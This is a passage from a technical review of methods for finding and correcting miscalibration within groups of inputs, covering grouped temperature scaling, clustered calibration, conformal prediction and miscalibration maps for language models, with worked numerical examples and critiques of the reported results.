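Averaging over several simple partitions can also partly correct for groups that none of them separates alone. A linear finder with two hard groups splits the feature space with one flat boundary. In the running example, where A consists of short science and long history questions, no such boundary in length and subject separates A from B, but a boundary can separate any one kind of question from the other three. Separating short science, for example, gives groups with accuracies of 0.8 and 0.667. Averaging the corrections from all four such splits gives a confidence of 0.733 on all of A and 0.667 on all of B, which is only a third of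 the way from the overall accuracy to each group's own accuracy.

### What grouping gained

The main experiment used nine image classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, with two groups, 20 partitions and λ = 0.1. For each classifier, Yang and colleagues drew 100 random splits of the test set, using 10% to fit the temperatures. Grouping reduced ECE by 5.03% on average for temperature scaling and by 8.92% for ensemble temperature scaling, which *CalArena* (2026) describes as a weighted combination of several simple calibration models.

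These are relative reductions of errors that were already small. For a ResNet-152 on CIFAR-10, temperature scaling had cut ECE from 2.49% to 0.86%, and grouping cut it further to 0.79%. The largest gains were for a VGG-19 on CIFAR-100, where grouping cut ECE from 4.85% to 4.14% when added to temperature scaling and from 4.72% to 3.60% when added to the ensemble. On a Swin network, temperature scaling raised ECE from 2.66% to 3.67%, and adding groups barely changed that, leaving it at 3.66%.

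The grouped methods also used more data, since the finder learned from the validation set. Yang and colleagues checked this by fitting the ungrouped methods on the validation data, the held-out data or both. Extra data usually did not help, but on four of the nine models at least one ungrouped result was better than both grouped ones. (Picking the best of six results afterwards favours the ungrouped side.)

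They varied the settings on the CIFAR-10 ResNet-152. Using more than two groups worsened ECE and log loss, which they attribute to having fewer examples in each group. Using more partitions helped. Results were worse with too little regularisation, because the finder learned groups peculiar to its training data, and with too much, because it could no longer learn useful groups. The differences were all small, with ECE staying between about 0.78% and 0.84%.

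ECE is poorly suited to evaluating this method because it misses errors that cancel between groups. Log loss is better evidence, and it was 0.1% to 0.9% lower than with ungrouped temperature scaling on all nine models. Yang and colleagues also measured PCE on the learned groups in a two-class version of CIFAR-10, where it was 1.74% with ungrouped temperature scaling and 1.41% with groups. Because the method learned those groups itself, this result is little evidence of better calibration on other groups.

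### Clustering first and correcting afterwards

Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport (2025), in *Clustered Calibration*, form the groups without looking at the model's errors. They take a representation of each input from the trained model. For a neural network this is the activations just before the output layer. For an ensemble of decision trees it is either a record of the leaf the input reaches in each tree or its SHAP values, which measure how far each feature pushed the prediction up or down. The k-means algorithm then divides the inputs into K clusters with similar representations. An input's weight in cluster k depends on its cosine distance d_k from the cluster's centre:

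w_k(x) = exp(−d_k²) / Σ_j exp(−d_j²)

Lavi and colleagues fit one global correction with parameters θ_0, such as a temperature. They then fit parameters θ_k for each cluster by minimising:

Σ_i w_k(x_i) · ℓ_i(θ_k) + λ · ‖θ_k − θ_0‖²

where ℓ_i is the log loss on example i. The second term shrinks each cluster's correction toward the global one. It matters most for small clusters, because the first term grows with the cluster's total weight and the penalty doesn't. A new input's confidence is the average of the clusters' corrected confidences, weighted by w_k(x).

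The weights are very soft. Cosine distance is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 1 for vectors at right angles. With four clusters, an input at one centre and at right angles to the other three has a weight of only 0.475 in its own cluster. Because each cluster's correction is fitted separately, the fits don't compensate for this mixing between clusters, and the corrections come out too weak, like the 0.736 above.

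The main tests used gradient-boosted trees on six tabular datasets about income, credit and health. The mean log loss was 0.3756 without correction, 0.2997 with the best global method and 0.2983 with the best clustered one, so global correction alone achieved about 98% of the improvement. Lavi and colleagues compared the best method of each kind on each dataset at six model sizes. The clustered method had the lower log loss in all 36 comparisons, by 0.49% on average. The largest gain, 1.55%, came from a credit dataset with only 690 rows, of which 138 were used for testing. On Adult (census incomes), Diabetes 130, WiDS and a dataset of intensive-care stays, the gains were between 0.12% and 0.17%.

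Shrinkage seems essential to this result. Removing it raised the log loss by an average of 1.29% on Adult and WiDS, where clustering had improved it by only 0.12% and 0.16%.

Results on images were mixed. On CIFAR-100, clustering lowered the log loss of vector scaling, which rescales and shifts each class's logit separately, from 1.626 to 1.616, but raised that of temperature scaling from 1.642 to 1.679. On ImageNet and BloodMNIST, a set of blood-cell images, clustering changed neither method's log loss by more than 0.0004.

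### Why ECE can rank soft corrections wrongly

On the six tabular datasets, clustering made ECE worse by 4.56% on average but improved the log loss. Lavi and colleagues argue that ECE is the wrong measure for soft corrections, and give an example in which half of the inputs have a true probability of 0.7 and the other half 0.3. A global model predicts 0.5 for every input. A soft, shrunken correction moves the predictions to 0.6 for the first half and 0.4 for the second, which is closer to the truth for every input.

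The log loss falls from 0.693 to −0.7 ln 0.6 − 0.3 ln 0.4 = 0.632, but ECE rises from 0 to 0.1. ECE rises because the correction moves the forecasts from one bin, where their errors cancelled, into two bins that are each off by 0.1. Lavi and colleagues prove that for any fixed set of confidence bins there is a problem on which this happens.

The correction lowers the Brier score from 0.25 to 0.22, and 0.21 of each score is irreducible. The other 0.04 before the correction was all grouping loss, which ECE can't detect. The 0.01 left afterwards is all calibration loss, which ECE can detect. The new forecasts therefore have a higher ECE, because they are miscalibrated, even though they are better overall. Since the two halves now have different confidences, ordinary recalibration can remove the calibration loss by moving 0.6 to 0.7 and 0.4 to 0.3.

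The same thing happens in the example with A and B:

| Correction | Confidence on A | Confidence on B | Log loss | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.700 | 0.700 | 0.611 | 0 |
| Soft groups, each fitted alone | 0.736 | 0.664 | 0.597 | 0.064 |
| Soft groups, fitted jointly | 0.800 | 0.600 | 0.587 | 0 |

ECE and log loss can rank two methods differently even when neither method uses groups. In Yang and colleagues' results for a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, ensemble temperature scaling had a lower ECE than plain temperature scaling (2.92% against 4.35%) but a higher log loss (0.848 against 0.828).

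Log loss doesn't show whether a gain came from better calibration or from telling cases apart better. On the tabular data, clustering also raised AUC, which measures only ranking, by 0.43% on average, so at least part of the gain came from better ranking.

### What is lost when groups are chosen for similarity

Lavi and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data, the best correction that uses both confidence and cluster has a Brier score at least as good as the best one that uses confidence alone. The same is true of any extra information about the input, though the gain is zero if the information is useless. The gain equals the variance of the clusters' true accuracies among inputs with the same confidence, and grouping inputs by similarity does nothing to make that variance large.

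In the running example, k-means with two clusters might well separate short questions from long ones. Both clusters would have an accuracy of 0.7, so correcting them separately would gain nothing. Four clusters could recover all four kinds of question and the full gain of 0.01, but each would contain only 250 answers. If the questions also differed strongly in some irrelevant yes-or-no attribute, recovering the four kinds could take eight clusters. Training a finder on the loss favors ignoring such an attribute, although with little data the finder may still use one by chance.

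The text experiments suggest that this happens in practice. Lavi and colleagues clustered film reviews from IMDB by the representations of DistilBERT, a small language model. The clusters were clearly separated, but their reliability curves largely overlapped. The researchers suggest that the clusters may reflect topic more than reliability. On these reviews, the model's confidence was a better guide to its errors than the clusters were. Methods that fit a separate correction in each confidence bin had a log loss of 0.300, compared with 0.324 for the best clustered method and 0.328 for the best global parametric method.

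Clusters can also look meaningful without revealing any miscalibration. On a stroke dataset, one cluster consisted mostly of people aged 60 to 78, 14.9% of whom had a stroke, and another mostly of people aged 13 to 29, almost none of whom did. A doctor could recognise both groups, but a model that already predicts these rates needs no correction for either, because the correction depends on the residual rather than the stroke rate.

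### Sharing corrections between many small regions

More clusters can capture finer differences but leave fewer examples in each. Barbera, Perini and colleagues (2026), in *Divide et Calibra*, try to avoid this trade-off by letting regions share parts of their corrections. They cut an image's feature vector into 64 segments and use vector quantisation to replace each segment with the nearest of 64 learned prototypes, or codewords. The sequence of codewords defines the image's region. There are 64^64 possible sequences, so most regions contain no examples.

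Each codeword has two lists of numbers, with one entry per class, and the correction for a region combines the lists of its 64 codewords. For ten classes, this takes 1,280 numbers. A rare region can get a reasonable correction if its codewords are common in other regions. The method first learns the codewords and a new output layer, then keeps these fixed and fits the corrections by log loss. The regions therefore come from similarity, as in Clustered Calibration, and only the corrections depend on the errors.

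Barbera and colleagues measured local calibration error, the gap between predicted probabilities and outcomes in a weighted neighbourhood of each input. Their method's error was 0.0059 on CIFAR-10, against 0.0079 for the next best method, and 0.0083 on TissueMNIST, a set of kidney-cell images, against 0.0208. The advantage was largest where examples were sparse.

However, most of the improvement came from the codewords and new output layer rather than the corrections. On CIFAR-10, they alone reduced the error from 0.0154 to 0.0065. A single global correction had a lower log loss on CIFAR-10 (0.332 against 0.350) and CIFAR-100 (1.154 against 1.237), though not on TissueMNIST. With 64 codewords, the local error on CIFAR-10 also depended on the number of segments: it was 0.0091 for 16 segments, 0.0059 for 64 and 0.0082 for 256. Barbera and colleagues acknowledge that the regions may help less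 if the fixed features don't reflect where the model is miscalibrated.

### Groups for prediction sets

Some systems return a set of possible answers instead of a confidence, with a guarantee that the set contains the true answer with, say, 90% probability. Conformal prediction is a standard way to build such sets. It scores each possible answer by how badly it fits the model's prediction, then finds a threshold that about 90% of the true answers in the calibration data score below. The set for a new input contains every answer that scores below the threshold. Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true answer. Like calibration, it can be right on average but wrong on groups. For example, one threshold might give 95% coverage on easy inputs and 85% on hard ones.

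Kiyani, Pappas and Hassani (2024), in *Conformal Prediction with Learned Features*, take the cooperative approach to this problem. A group finder assigns soft weights h_k(x) to m groups, each group has a threshold t_k, and both minimise the same loss:

(1/n) · Σ_i Σ_k h_k(x_i) · ℓ(t_k, s_i)

where s_i is the score of the true answer for example i. The pinball loss ℓ is 0.1·(t − s) when the threshold t is at or above s, and 0.9·(s − t) when it is below. A threshold that is too low therefore costs nine times as much as one that is too high by the same amount, and the best threshold for a group is the one that 90% of its scores stay below.

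The paper's opening example shows why the finder should use errors. The outcome is x plus random noise, and the noise is larger when x is positive. The best prediction is x everywhere, so knowing the sign of x doesn't improve the prediction, but the thresholds should depend on it. In a larger simulation, ten yes-or-no attributes affected the noise. A competing method was given the groups defined by nine of them. The learned groups, found without that information, gave similar coverage on those groups and better coverage on the two defined by the tenth.

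Kiyani and colleagues also derive how the number of groups, m, should depend on the number of examples, n. They bound the average squared gap between the coverage at each input and 90% by a sum of terms. One term shrinks like 1/√m, because more thresholds can fit finer differences. Another grows with m, roughly like √(m·ln n / n), because each threshold has less data. A third reflects groups that the finder cannot express. The method has only these approximate guarantees, because the finder and the thresholds learn from the same calibration data.

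*Self-Organized Conformal Prediction* (Berthier, Shokry and colleagues, 2026) groups inputs by similarity and computes a threshold for each group. The method uses only the training inputs to train a self-organising map, a grid of prototypes on which neighbours tend to be similar. It then assigns each new input to the cell of its nearest prototype. Because the cells are fixed without the calibration data, a threshold computed from one cell's calibration examples guarantees at least 90% coverage in that cell, averaged over possible calibration sets. If a cell has fewer than nine calibration examples, however, its threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. To avoid this, the method can borrow examples from neighbouring cells. The guarantee then holds exactly only for the combined cells, and for the central cell it weakens by an amount that depends on how much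 the cells' scores differ.

Across ten datasets, borrowing reduced the average gap between group coverage and 90% by 14.8% compared with a single threshold, and made the sets 3.0% larger. The gap shrank by only 2.7% and 1.1% on the two smallest datasets, which had 154 and 58 calibration examples.

Berthier and colleagues measured the gap on 25 separate k-means clusters to avoid evaluating the method on its own cells. But those clusters, like the cells, group inputs by similarity in the same representation. If coverage were too low on one set of inputs and too high on another, and every cluster contained equal amounts of both, neither the map nor the audit would show these errors.

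## How can hidden overconfidence and underconfidence in language models be mapped?

Grouping inputs by similarity hides errors when the model errs in opposite directions on similar inputs. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar avoid this by learning the measure of similarity. They train a small network to rearrange a language model's inputs so that those with the same kind of error lie close together, then average the residuals of neighbouring inputs. The averages map where the model is overconfident or underconfident.

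### The miscalibration field

The map shows what they call the miscalibration field, which is the expected residual at each input:

δ(x) = E[y − p(x) | x] = p*(x) − p(x)

where p(x) is the model's confidence and p*(x) is the true probability. In the running example of 1,000 answers at confidence 0.7, the field is +0.1 on every question in A and −0.1 on every question in B. Its average is zero, but its mean square is 0.01, which is how much a perfect correction would lower the Brier score.

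A field can vary even when there are no hidden groups. Suppose a model is calibrated at confidence 0.5 and overconfident at 0.9. Its field differs between inputs, but an ordinary reliability diagram would show the problem, and recalibration based on confidence alone would fix it. Only the variation among inputs with the same confidence is hidden. Grouping loss measures the size of that variation, but a map must also show which inputs the errors affect. *Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) proposes new estimators of grouping loss.

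The field has a separate value for every input, so no finite dataset can determine it without further assumptions, as Zhao and colleagues' proof about individual calibration implies. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar assume that some learnable representation places inputs with similar field values close together.

### Learning which inputs are neighbours

The method starts from the language model's hidden state, the list of numbers in its last layer once it has read the whole prompt. The language model itself stays fixed. A small network φ with two hidden layers converts the hidden state into a point with 128 coordinates, at distance 1 from the origin. The estimated field at x is then a weighted average of the residuals r_i of labelled training examples:

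δ̂(x) = Σ_i K(x, x_i) · r_i / Σ_i K(x, x_i)

K(x, x_i) = exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(x_i)‖² / σ²)

An example at the same point as x has a weight of 1, and the weight falls toward zero with distance. The bandwidth σ sets how fast it falls.

The representation φ limits how accurate the estimate can be. In the running example, if φ kept only the length of a question, residuals from A (short science and long history questions) and B would cancel in every neighbourhood, and the estimated field would be zero everywhere. If φ separated A from B, the estimates would be +0.1 on A and −0.1 on B.

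The training loss rewards representations in which residuals don't cancel:

loss = −(1/n) · Σ_i δ̂(x_i)² + λ · (1/n) · Σ_i max(0, 20 − m_i)²

Here m_i = Σ_j K(x_i, x_j) is the mass of the neighbourhood around example i, roughly its number of close neighbours. The mean of δ̂² is high when the averages are far from zero in either direction. In the example, it is 0 for the representation that keeps only length and 0.01 for the one that separates A from B. With unlimited data, no representation could score higher than the mean squared field, because averaging different values lowers their mean square.

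With finite data, φ can score much higher by moving every training example away from the others. Each example counts as its own neighbour, so δ̂ would then equal its residual, which is +0.3 or −0.7. The mean square would be 0.21, of which 0.20 is noise. The other part of the loss prevents this by penalising neighbourhoods with a mass below 20.

A mass of 20 is still small. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar prove that, for a fixed representation, the variance of the average is at most the variance of a single residual divided by the mass. With a variance of 0.21 and a mass of 20, the standard deviation could be as high as 0.10, which is as large as the field in the example. The final estimates are less noisy than this suggests, because they use up to 20,000 examples, while training computes the mass within batches of 1,024. A neighbourhood with a mass of 20 in a batch would have a mass of about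 390 among 20,000 examples, which would lower the limit on the standard deviation to 0.023. But the proof doesn't cover a representation that was trained on the residuals, and it is an open question when such a representation recovers the true field.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also have to set the bandwidth σ and the penalty strength λ. They add the estimated field to the model's confidence on validation examples and choose the values that give the lowest Brier score. In the running example, a field of the right size but with random signs would raise the score by 0.01 instead of lowering it. The training loss is unsuitable for this choice because its scale changes with σ and a lower loss may only mean more fitted noise.

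### Averaging residuals or predicting them

Searching for miscalibrated groups amounts to predicting the residual, so a simpler method would train a network to predict it directly. The two methods are closely related. If the neighbourhoods were non-overlapping groups, the mean of δ̂² would equal the reduction in squared error from predicting each residual by its group's average.

A network that predicts residuals and the neighbourhood method treat noise differently. A single residual is almost all noise, and more data doesn't make it less noisy unless the same input recurs. The network has to find the pattern by fitting these individual values. The neighbourhood method also learns from noisy residuals, but each of its estimates has to be an average over many examples.

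Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared the methods on synthetic data, where they knew the true field. They drew points from a square and shifted the log-odds of the true probability away from the model's by A·sin(2πk·t), where t is the position along a fixed direction. A sets the strength of the miscalibration, and k sets how quickly overconfidence and underconfidence alternate. With A = 1, direct prediction worked for k = 1 and k = 2, got much worse at k = 3, and had a correlation near zero with the true field at k = 4 and k = 5. The same pattern held even for a network with three layers of 1,024 units, trained for 300 passes through the data. The neighbourhood method kept a high correlation at every k with a smaller network, which had two layers of 256 units and trained for at most 100 passes.

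### When the map fails

An easier synthetic test used three clusters of points. The true log-odds were 1 higher than the model's in one cluster, 1 lower in another and the same in the third. At a confidence of 0.5, the true probabilities were therefore 0.73, 0.27 and 0.5. The model looked close to calibrated on the overall reliability diagram because the errors cancelled. The estimated field, learned without the cluster labels, had a correlation of 0.95 with the true field on test data.

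On the wave-shaped fields, recovery worsened as the waves became weaker and more rapid. Small bandwidths were needed to follow rapid changes, but they gave unstable results unless the penalty on small neighbourhoods was strong enough. Large bandwidths blurred the waves regardless of the penalty.

Weak fields also make it hard to choose the settings. For each field, the researchers compared the correlation under the settings chosen by validation Brier score with the best correlation any settings achieved. The median loss in correlation over 25 combinations of A and k was only 0.008, but at A = 0.2 the loss was 0.41 for k = 2 and 0.56 for k = 4. The researchers attribute such failures to cases where all settings perform about equally well. That can't explain these two, because losses this large mean that some other settings did far better than the chosen ones.

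A shortage of validation data is a more likely reason. At A = 0.2, the true probability differs from a confidence of 0.5 by at most 0.05, so even the perfect correction lowers the Brier score by only about 0.00125. With 1,000 validation examples, the standard error of that improvement is about 0.0011. At A = 1, the improvement is about 0.028, roughly five times its own standard error.

### Twelve base models

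The main study covers 12 base models, which are trained only to predict text and not further trained to follow instructions. They come from the Qwen3, Ministral 3, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families and have between 1 and 14 billion parameters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested each model on four datasets and learned a separate map for each of the 48 model-dataset pairs. They used 80% of each dataset for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing.

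Three of the datasets contain multiple-choice questions. MMLU covers many academic subjects, MMLU-Pro is a harder version with up to ten options, and MedMCQA covers medicine. The model's confidence is the probability it gives to its preferred answer letter, after rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to one.

HH-RLHF contains pairs of chatbot responses and records which one a person preferred. The confidence here is the probability that the person preferred response A, which changes what the sign of the field means. If the model gives A a probability of 0.2 and the true probability is 0.4, the residual is positive and the input counts as underconfident. But the model also gives B a probability of 0.8 when the true probability is 0.6, which most people would call overconfident.

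The researchers called a test input overconfident if its estimated field was below −0.05 and underconfident if it was above +0.05. They then measured the calibration error of each region with a smoothed version of ECE that needs no bins, and subtracted the error on the whole test set from that of the worse region. In 18 of the 48 pairs this gap was at least 0.06. By dataset, their bootstrap estimates (averages over repeated resampling of the test set) were:

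| Dataset | Models with a gap of at least 0.06 | Largest gap | Share of test inputs in that region |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 7 of 12 | 0.132 (Qwen3-8B) | 35.6% |
| MMLU | 6 of 12 | 0.124 (Llama-3.2-3B) | 41.1% |
| MedMCQA | 3 of 12 | 0.084 (Llama-3.2-1B) | 39.2% |
| MMLU-Pro | 2 of 12 | 0.110 (Gemma-3-1B) | 0.7% |

According to the main text, the worst regions in the 18 pairs held 41% of test examples on average, but the bootstrap estimates for the same pairs average only about 26%. The paper doesn't explain the difference. By either figure, most of these regions are large. An exception is Gemma's region on MMLU-Pro, which held 0.7% of about 1,200 test questions. That is about eight questions, too few to measure a calibration error.

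A poorly calibrated model can still have a small gap. If it is equally overconfident on every input, the overconfident region is the whole test set and the gap is zero. Changing the threshold from 0.05 made little difference. With thresholds from 0.01 to 0.15, between 14 and 20 pairs had a gap above 0.06.

To see whether learning the representation was necessary, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also averaged residuals among neighbours in the raw hidden states. The resulting fields were mostly negative, which indicates general overconfidence, but they varied little between inputs. The worse region had a higher error than the whole test set in 58% of pairs with raw hidden states and in 80% with learned representations. These percentages are weak evidence because they count positive gaps of any size, and picking the worse of two regions makes a positive gap more likely. Rerunning the method on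 shuffled labels gave smaller gaps in all six pairs tested, which is better evidence against chance.

### Correcting confidence locally

The map can also correct the model. The local correction adds the estimated field to the confidence, at a strength chosen on validation data.

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar compared it with temperature scaling and isotonic regression. Isotonic regression fits the best rule for turning confidences into probabilities without reversing their order. It is much more flexible than temperature scaling but still treats all inputs with the same confidence alike. If the field depended only on confidence, isotonic regression could correct most of it, so the comparison also tests whether the errors are hidden.

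Isotonic regression and temperature scaling improved overall calibration on the test set, but their effects within the regions were less consistent, and they often worsened calibration on inputs where it had been good. For example, suppose a model gives a confidence of 0.7 to 500 answers that are right 70% of the time and to 500 others that are right 60% of the time. The best single correction is 0.65, which halves the error on the overconfident answers but creates an error of 0.05 on the others. The local correction reduced the error in both the overconfident and the underconfident regions and didn't increase it elsewhere. Its advantage over isotonic regression on the worst region was larger where the field varied more.

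The comparison somewhat favours the local correction, because its own field defines the regions used for the comparison. But the test labels were not used to define those regions, so correcting with a field of pure noise would have tended to make calibration worse.

In several model families, the field varied more in larger models. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest that larger models may improve unevenly, with confidence becoming more accurate in some areas but not in others. This is weak evidence about frontier models, because the study covers three sizes per family and none above 14 billion parameters. The gaps also don't consistently rise with model size. On HH-RLHF, in order of size, they are 0.083, 0.101 and 0.132 for Qwen3, but 0.011, 0.106 and 0.002 for Llama.

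The map is also less useful for reporting a weakness than for correcting one. It divides a test set into an overconfident region, an underconfident region and the rest, and a developer would not recognise a region with a third of all questions as a group. For Qwen3-8B on MMLU-Pro, the raw hidden states clustered largely by subject, while the learned representation separated inputs by the sign and size of the field and mixed subjects within each region. An audit by subject could therefore have missed these regions, but nobody knows what their inputs have in common or why the model fails on them.

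### Instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar chose base models partly because earlier work had found them better calibrated and because their confidences cover more of the range from 0 to 1. Most people use models that have been trained further, and this training affects calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) compares six base models with their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning improved accuracy by 3.7% on average but increased ECE by 13.1%. Putting the questions in the usual chat format added another 2.7%.

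Stated confidence, which a chat model gives in words or numbers as part of its answer, is often coarse as well. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 91.4% of the confidences stated by models without a reasoning stage were multiples of 5%, compared with 61.1% for reasoning models. The correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right was 0.48 for the models without reasoning and 0.94 for the five reasoning models. When a model gives the same few numbers to very different questions, a correction based on confidence alone can do little to distinguish those questions.

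Most of the evidence on these models comes from comparing whole benchmarks, which are groups named in advance, but even these comparisons show large differences. In *BAS* (2026), the frontier and other large models had an ECE near zero on MedQA, which has multiple-choice medical questions. On SimpleQA, which has short factual questions without answer options, every model had an ECE between 49.0% and 84.2%. *Beyond Calibration: Temporal LLM Confidence Assessment Across Languages and Local Settings* (2026) compares the confidence that models state before and after solving a problem. On logic problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6's ECE rose from 0.341 before solving to 0.472 afterwards, so working through a problem made its confidence less reliable. GPT-5.4 had an ECE of 0.483 before solving. Both models did better on TriviaQA, which has trivia questions.

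Training a reasoning model to be calibrated doesn't remove such differences. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) examines RLCR, a form of reinforcement learning that rewards calibrated confidence. The trained model's average confidence exceeded its accuracy by 23.0 points on MinervaMath, a set of mathematics problems, and by 52.4 points on NQOpen, a set of factual questions. ECE was almost identical to these differences, at 23.05% and 52.43%, so the model must have been overconfident in nearly all the confidence bins. No single correction would suit both benchmarks, because subtracting 23 points everywhere would leave the answers on NQOpen about 29 points too confident. An extra stage of training before RLCR lowered the ECE to 12.00% on MinervaMath and 30.89% on NQOpen.

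In 2024, Chen and colleagues had already found both overconfidence and underconfidence within one benchmark, in instruction-tuned models that answered questions about people, businesses and songs. Some groups learned from the models' internal representations revealed underconfidence that didn't show up when the questions were split by attributes such as popularity. Correcting each learned group separately helped on these questions and on two other sets with short answers, but had no advantage on two sets that required longer, open-ended answers. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar leave open-ended generation to future work because their residuals need an outcome of 1 or 0. In *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026) found that the reasoning model Qwen3-8B could be overconfident or underconfident within a single topic and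 confidence level, depending on how it had reasoned.

In *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?*, Dey, Kumar and colleagues (2026) measured how much information a single confidence score leaves out. They studied four models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, of which at least the Llama and Mistral models appear to be instruction-tuned. For each model, they trained a predictor of whether its answer was correct, using the hidden states, the probabilities of all the options and which option the model chose. They then replaced this predictor with the closest rule that uses only the original confidence score and preserves its ranking of answers.

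On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the replacement raised the Brier score by 0.012 to 0.017 for all four models, slightly more than the 0.01 in the running example. On ARC Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the increase was clear for only one model. The hidden states also did not account for all of the advantage. In six of eight cases, they gave no clear improvement over a predictor that had only the option probabilities and the chosen option. Some of the hidden error may therefore vary with something as simple as whether the model answered yes or no.

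Dey and colleagues also test whether any pattern remains in the residuals after a correction. They multiply the residuals of answers to two different prompts, weight the product by how similar the answers' features are, and average over all pairs of prompts. If every confidence is correct, the expected average is zero. In the running example, with a weight of 1 for two questions in the same group and 0 otherwise, the expected average is 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. No residual is multiplied by itself, so the average doesn't contain the noise that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar need their penalty to control. Leaving out pairs of answers to the same prompt also matters, because such answers often share a mistake.

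In simulations where the errors of two groups cancelled at every confidence level, this test detected the errors, but a version that used only the confidence did not. When there was nothing to find, tests with fixed features raised a false alarm in 4.9% to 5.9% of runs, close to the intended 5%. The result applies only to the chosen measure of similarity, and a positive result doesn't show which inputs are responsible.

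## What does an adversary add to the search for miscalibrated groups?

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar searched once for miscalibration in a fixed language model. An adversarial method repeats the search after every small correction. It trains a group finder to raise a measure of group calibration error and, alongside it, a correction to lower the same measure. The learner-auditor game of Kearns and colleagues had the same form, but it dealt with false positive rates and its auditor was a linear regression. In AdvCali, which Wang and colleagues proposed in March 2025, both players are neural networks and the target is confidence.

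AdvCali corrects graph neural networks, which classify the nodes of a graph, such as papers in a citation graph. They predict each node's class by combining its features with those of its neighbours.

Graph neural networks are often underconfident, whereas image classifiers are typically overconfident. According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), the gap between confidence and accuracy varies with a node's degree (its number of links) and with homophily, the tendency of linked nodes to share a class. Earlier corrections used hand-picked factors like these. *Interpretable structural temperature scaling for calibrating graph neural networks and point-cloud segmentation* (2026) lists the five used by GATS, which predicts a temperature for each node: general underconfidence, the diversity of the predicted distributions, distance to the training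 nodes, relative confidence, and similarity to the neighbourhood. Another method groups nodes into bins by the estimated share of their neighbours in the same class and fits one temperature per bin.

Wang and colleagues object that choosing groups by one factor can leave errors in groups defined by another, and that the factor that matters differs between graphs. GATS made calibration worse for the best-connected nodes on Pubmed and for one of the seven classes on Cora, a smaller citation graph.

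### The calibrator and the group finder

The classifier stays fixed, and two further networks train on top of it. The calibrator takes the graph and the classifier's logits and returns a temperature t_i for each node i. Dividing the node's logits by t_i and applying the softmax gives its corrected probabilities. The group finder takes the graph and the corrected logits, passes them through two layers of a graph network and a softmax, and returns soft memberships g_ik in K groups. With the group sizes, accuracies and mean confidences defined earlier, the shared measure is:

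Group-ECE = Σ_k (N_k / N) · (acc_k − conf_k)²

where N is the total size of all groups. The training objective is:

min over the calibrator, max over the finder: cross-entropy + λ · Group-ECE

Cross-entropy is the log loss of the corrected probabilities on labelled nodes, and λ sets the weight of the group term. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The calibrator computes temperatures and corrected probabilities for all nodes.
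2. The finder computes memberships from the corrected logits.
3. The finder's parameters take a step that raises Group-ECE.
4. The calibrator's parameters take a step that lowers cross-entropy plus λ times Group-ECE.

The groups have no temperatures of their own, unlike those in Yang, Zhan and Gan. They only change what the calibrator learns, so the calibrator alone can correct a new prediction.

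The printed formulas divide sums over labelled nodes by the weight of all nodes, which causes two problems. If 15% of the nodes in every group have labels, each gap shrinks to 15% of its true size and Group-ECE shrinks to about 2% of its true size. The finder can also raise the loss without finding any miscalibration, by putting labelled and unlabelled nodes in different groups. Dividing by the labelled weight fixes both problems.

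The cross-entropy is printed as a sum over nodes, while Group-ECE is an average. In the running example of 1,000 answers, the right correction would lower the summed cross-entropy by 24 but the group term by only 1, even with λ at 100 and the normaliser repaired. Since λ clearly affected the experiments at values between 0.1 and 100, the code probably averages both.

### The game on 1,000 answers

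Treat the 1,000 answers as labelled nodes, all with confidence 0.7. The model is right on 80% of A and 60% of B. Suppose the finder has two groups and gives each answer in A a membership of 0.5 + e in group 1, and each answer in B a membership of 0.5 − e. Suppose the calibrator has moved the confidence to 0.7 + a on A and 0.7 − a on B. Both groups then have a size of 500 and residuals of ±2e(0.1 − a), so:

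Group-ECE = 4e² · (0.1 − a)²

| Memberships in group 1 (A, B) | Confidence (A, B) | Group-ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.0036 |
| 1, 0 | 0.70, 0.70 | 0.0100 |
| 0.8, 0.2 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.0009 |
| 1, 0 | 0.75, 0.65 | 0.0025 |
| any | 0.80, 0.60 | 0 |

The finder can't move away from exactly equal memberships. Group-ECE is zero there, and because it can't be negative, that is its minimum and the slope is zero in every direction. The finder's slope is 8e(0.1 − a)², which is small when the memberships are nearly equal. Random starting weights make exact equality unlikely, but the search can still begin slowly.

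Once the memberships favor the correct groups, the calibrator can make the full correction even if they are blurred. With memberships of 0.8 and 0.2, Group-ECE is 0.36 × (0.1 − a)², which is lowest at a = 0.1. Adding the blurred groups' residuals to the confidence brought it only to 0.736 on A, but here the calibrator keeps adjusting the confidence until the residuals are zero. Blurring makes each adjustment smaller but doesn't change the final result. However, the calibrator must be able to distinguish A from B. If it could use only the length of a question, Group-ECE would stay at 0.01 no matter how well the finder separated the groups.

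The finder's slope also shrinks to zero as a approaches 0.1, because less miscalibration remains to be found. If the calibrator learns quickly, the memberships may stop changing while they are still vague, and after a full correction any memberships score zero. The groups at the end of training therefore don't reliably show where the original classifier was miscalibrated. An auditor should instead train a finder against the uncorrected classifier.

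### Errors that still cancel

Group-ECE compares accuracy with mean confidence only once per group, so despite its name it does not measure the ECE within each group. Suppose a group contains 250 answers at confidence 0.9, of which 200 are right, and 250 at confidence 0.5, of which 150 are right. The group's accuracy and mean confidence are both 0.7, so the group adds nothing to Group-ECE, although its ECE is 0.1. Errors also cancel between inputs with the same confidence, as when a finder groups the 1,000 answers by length.

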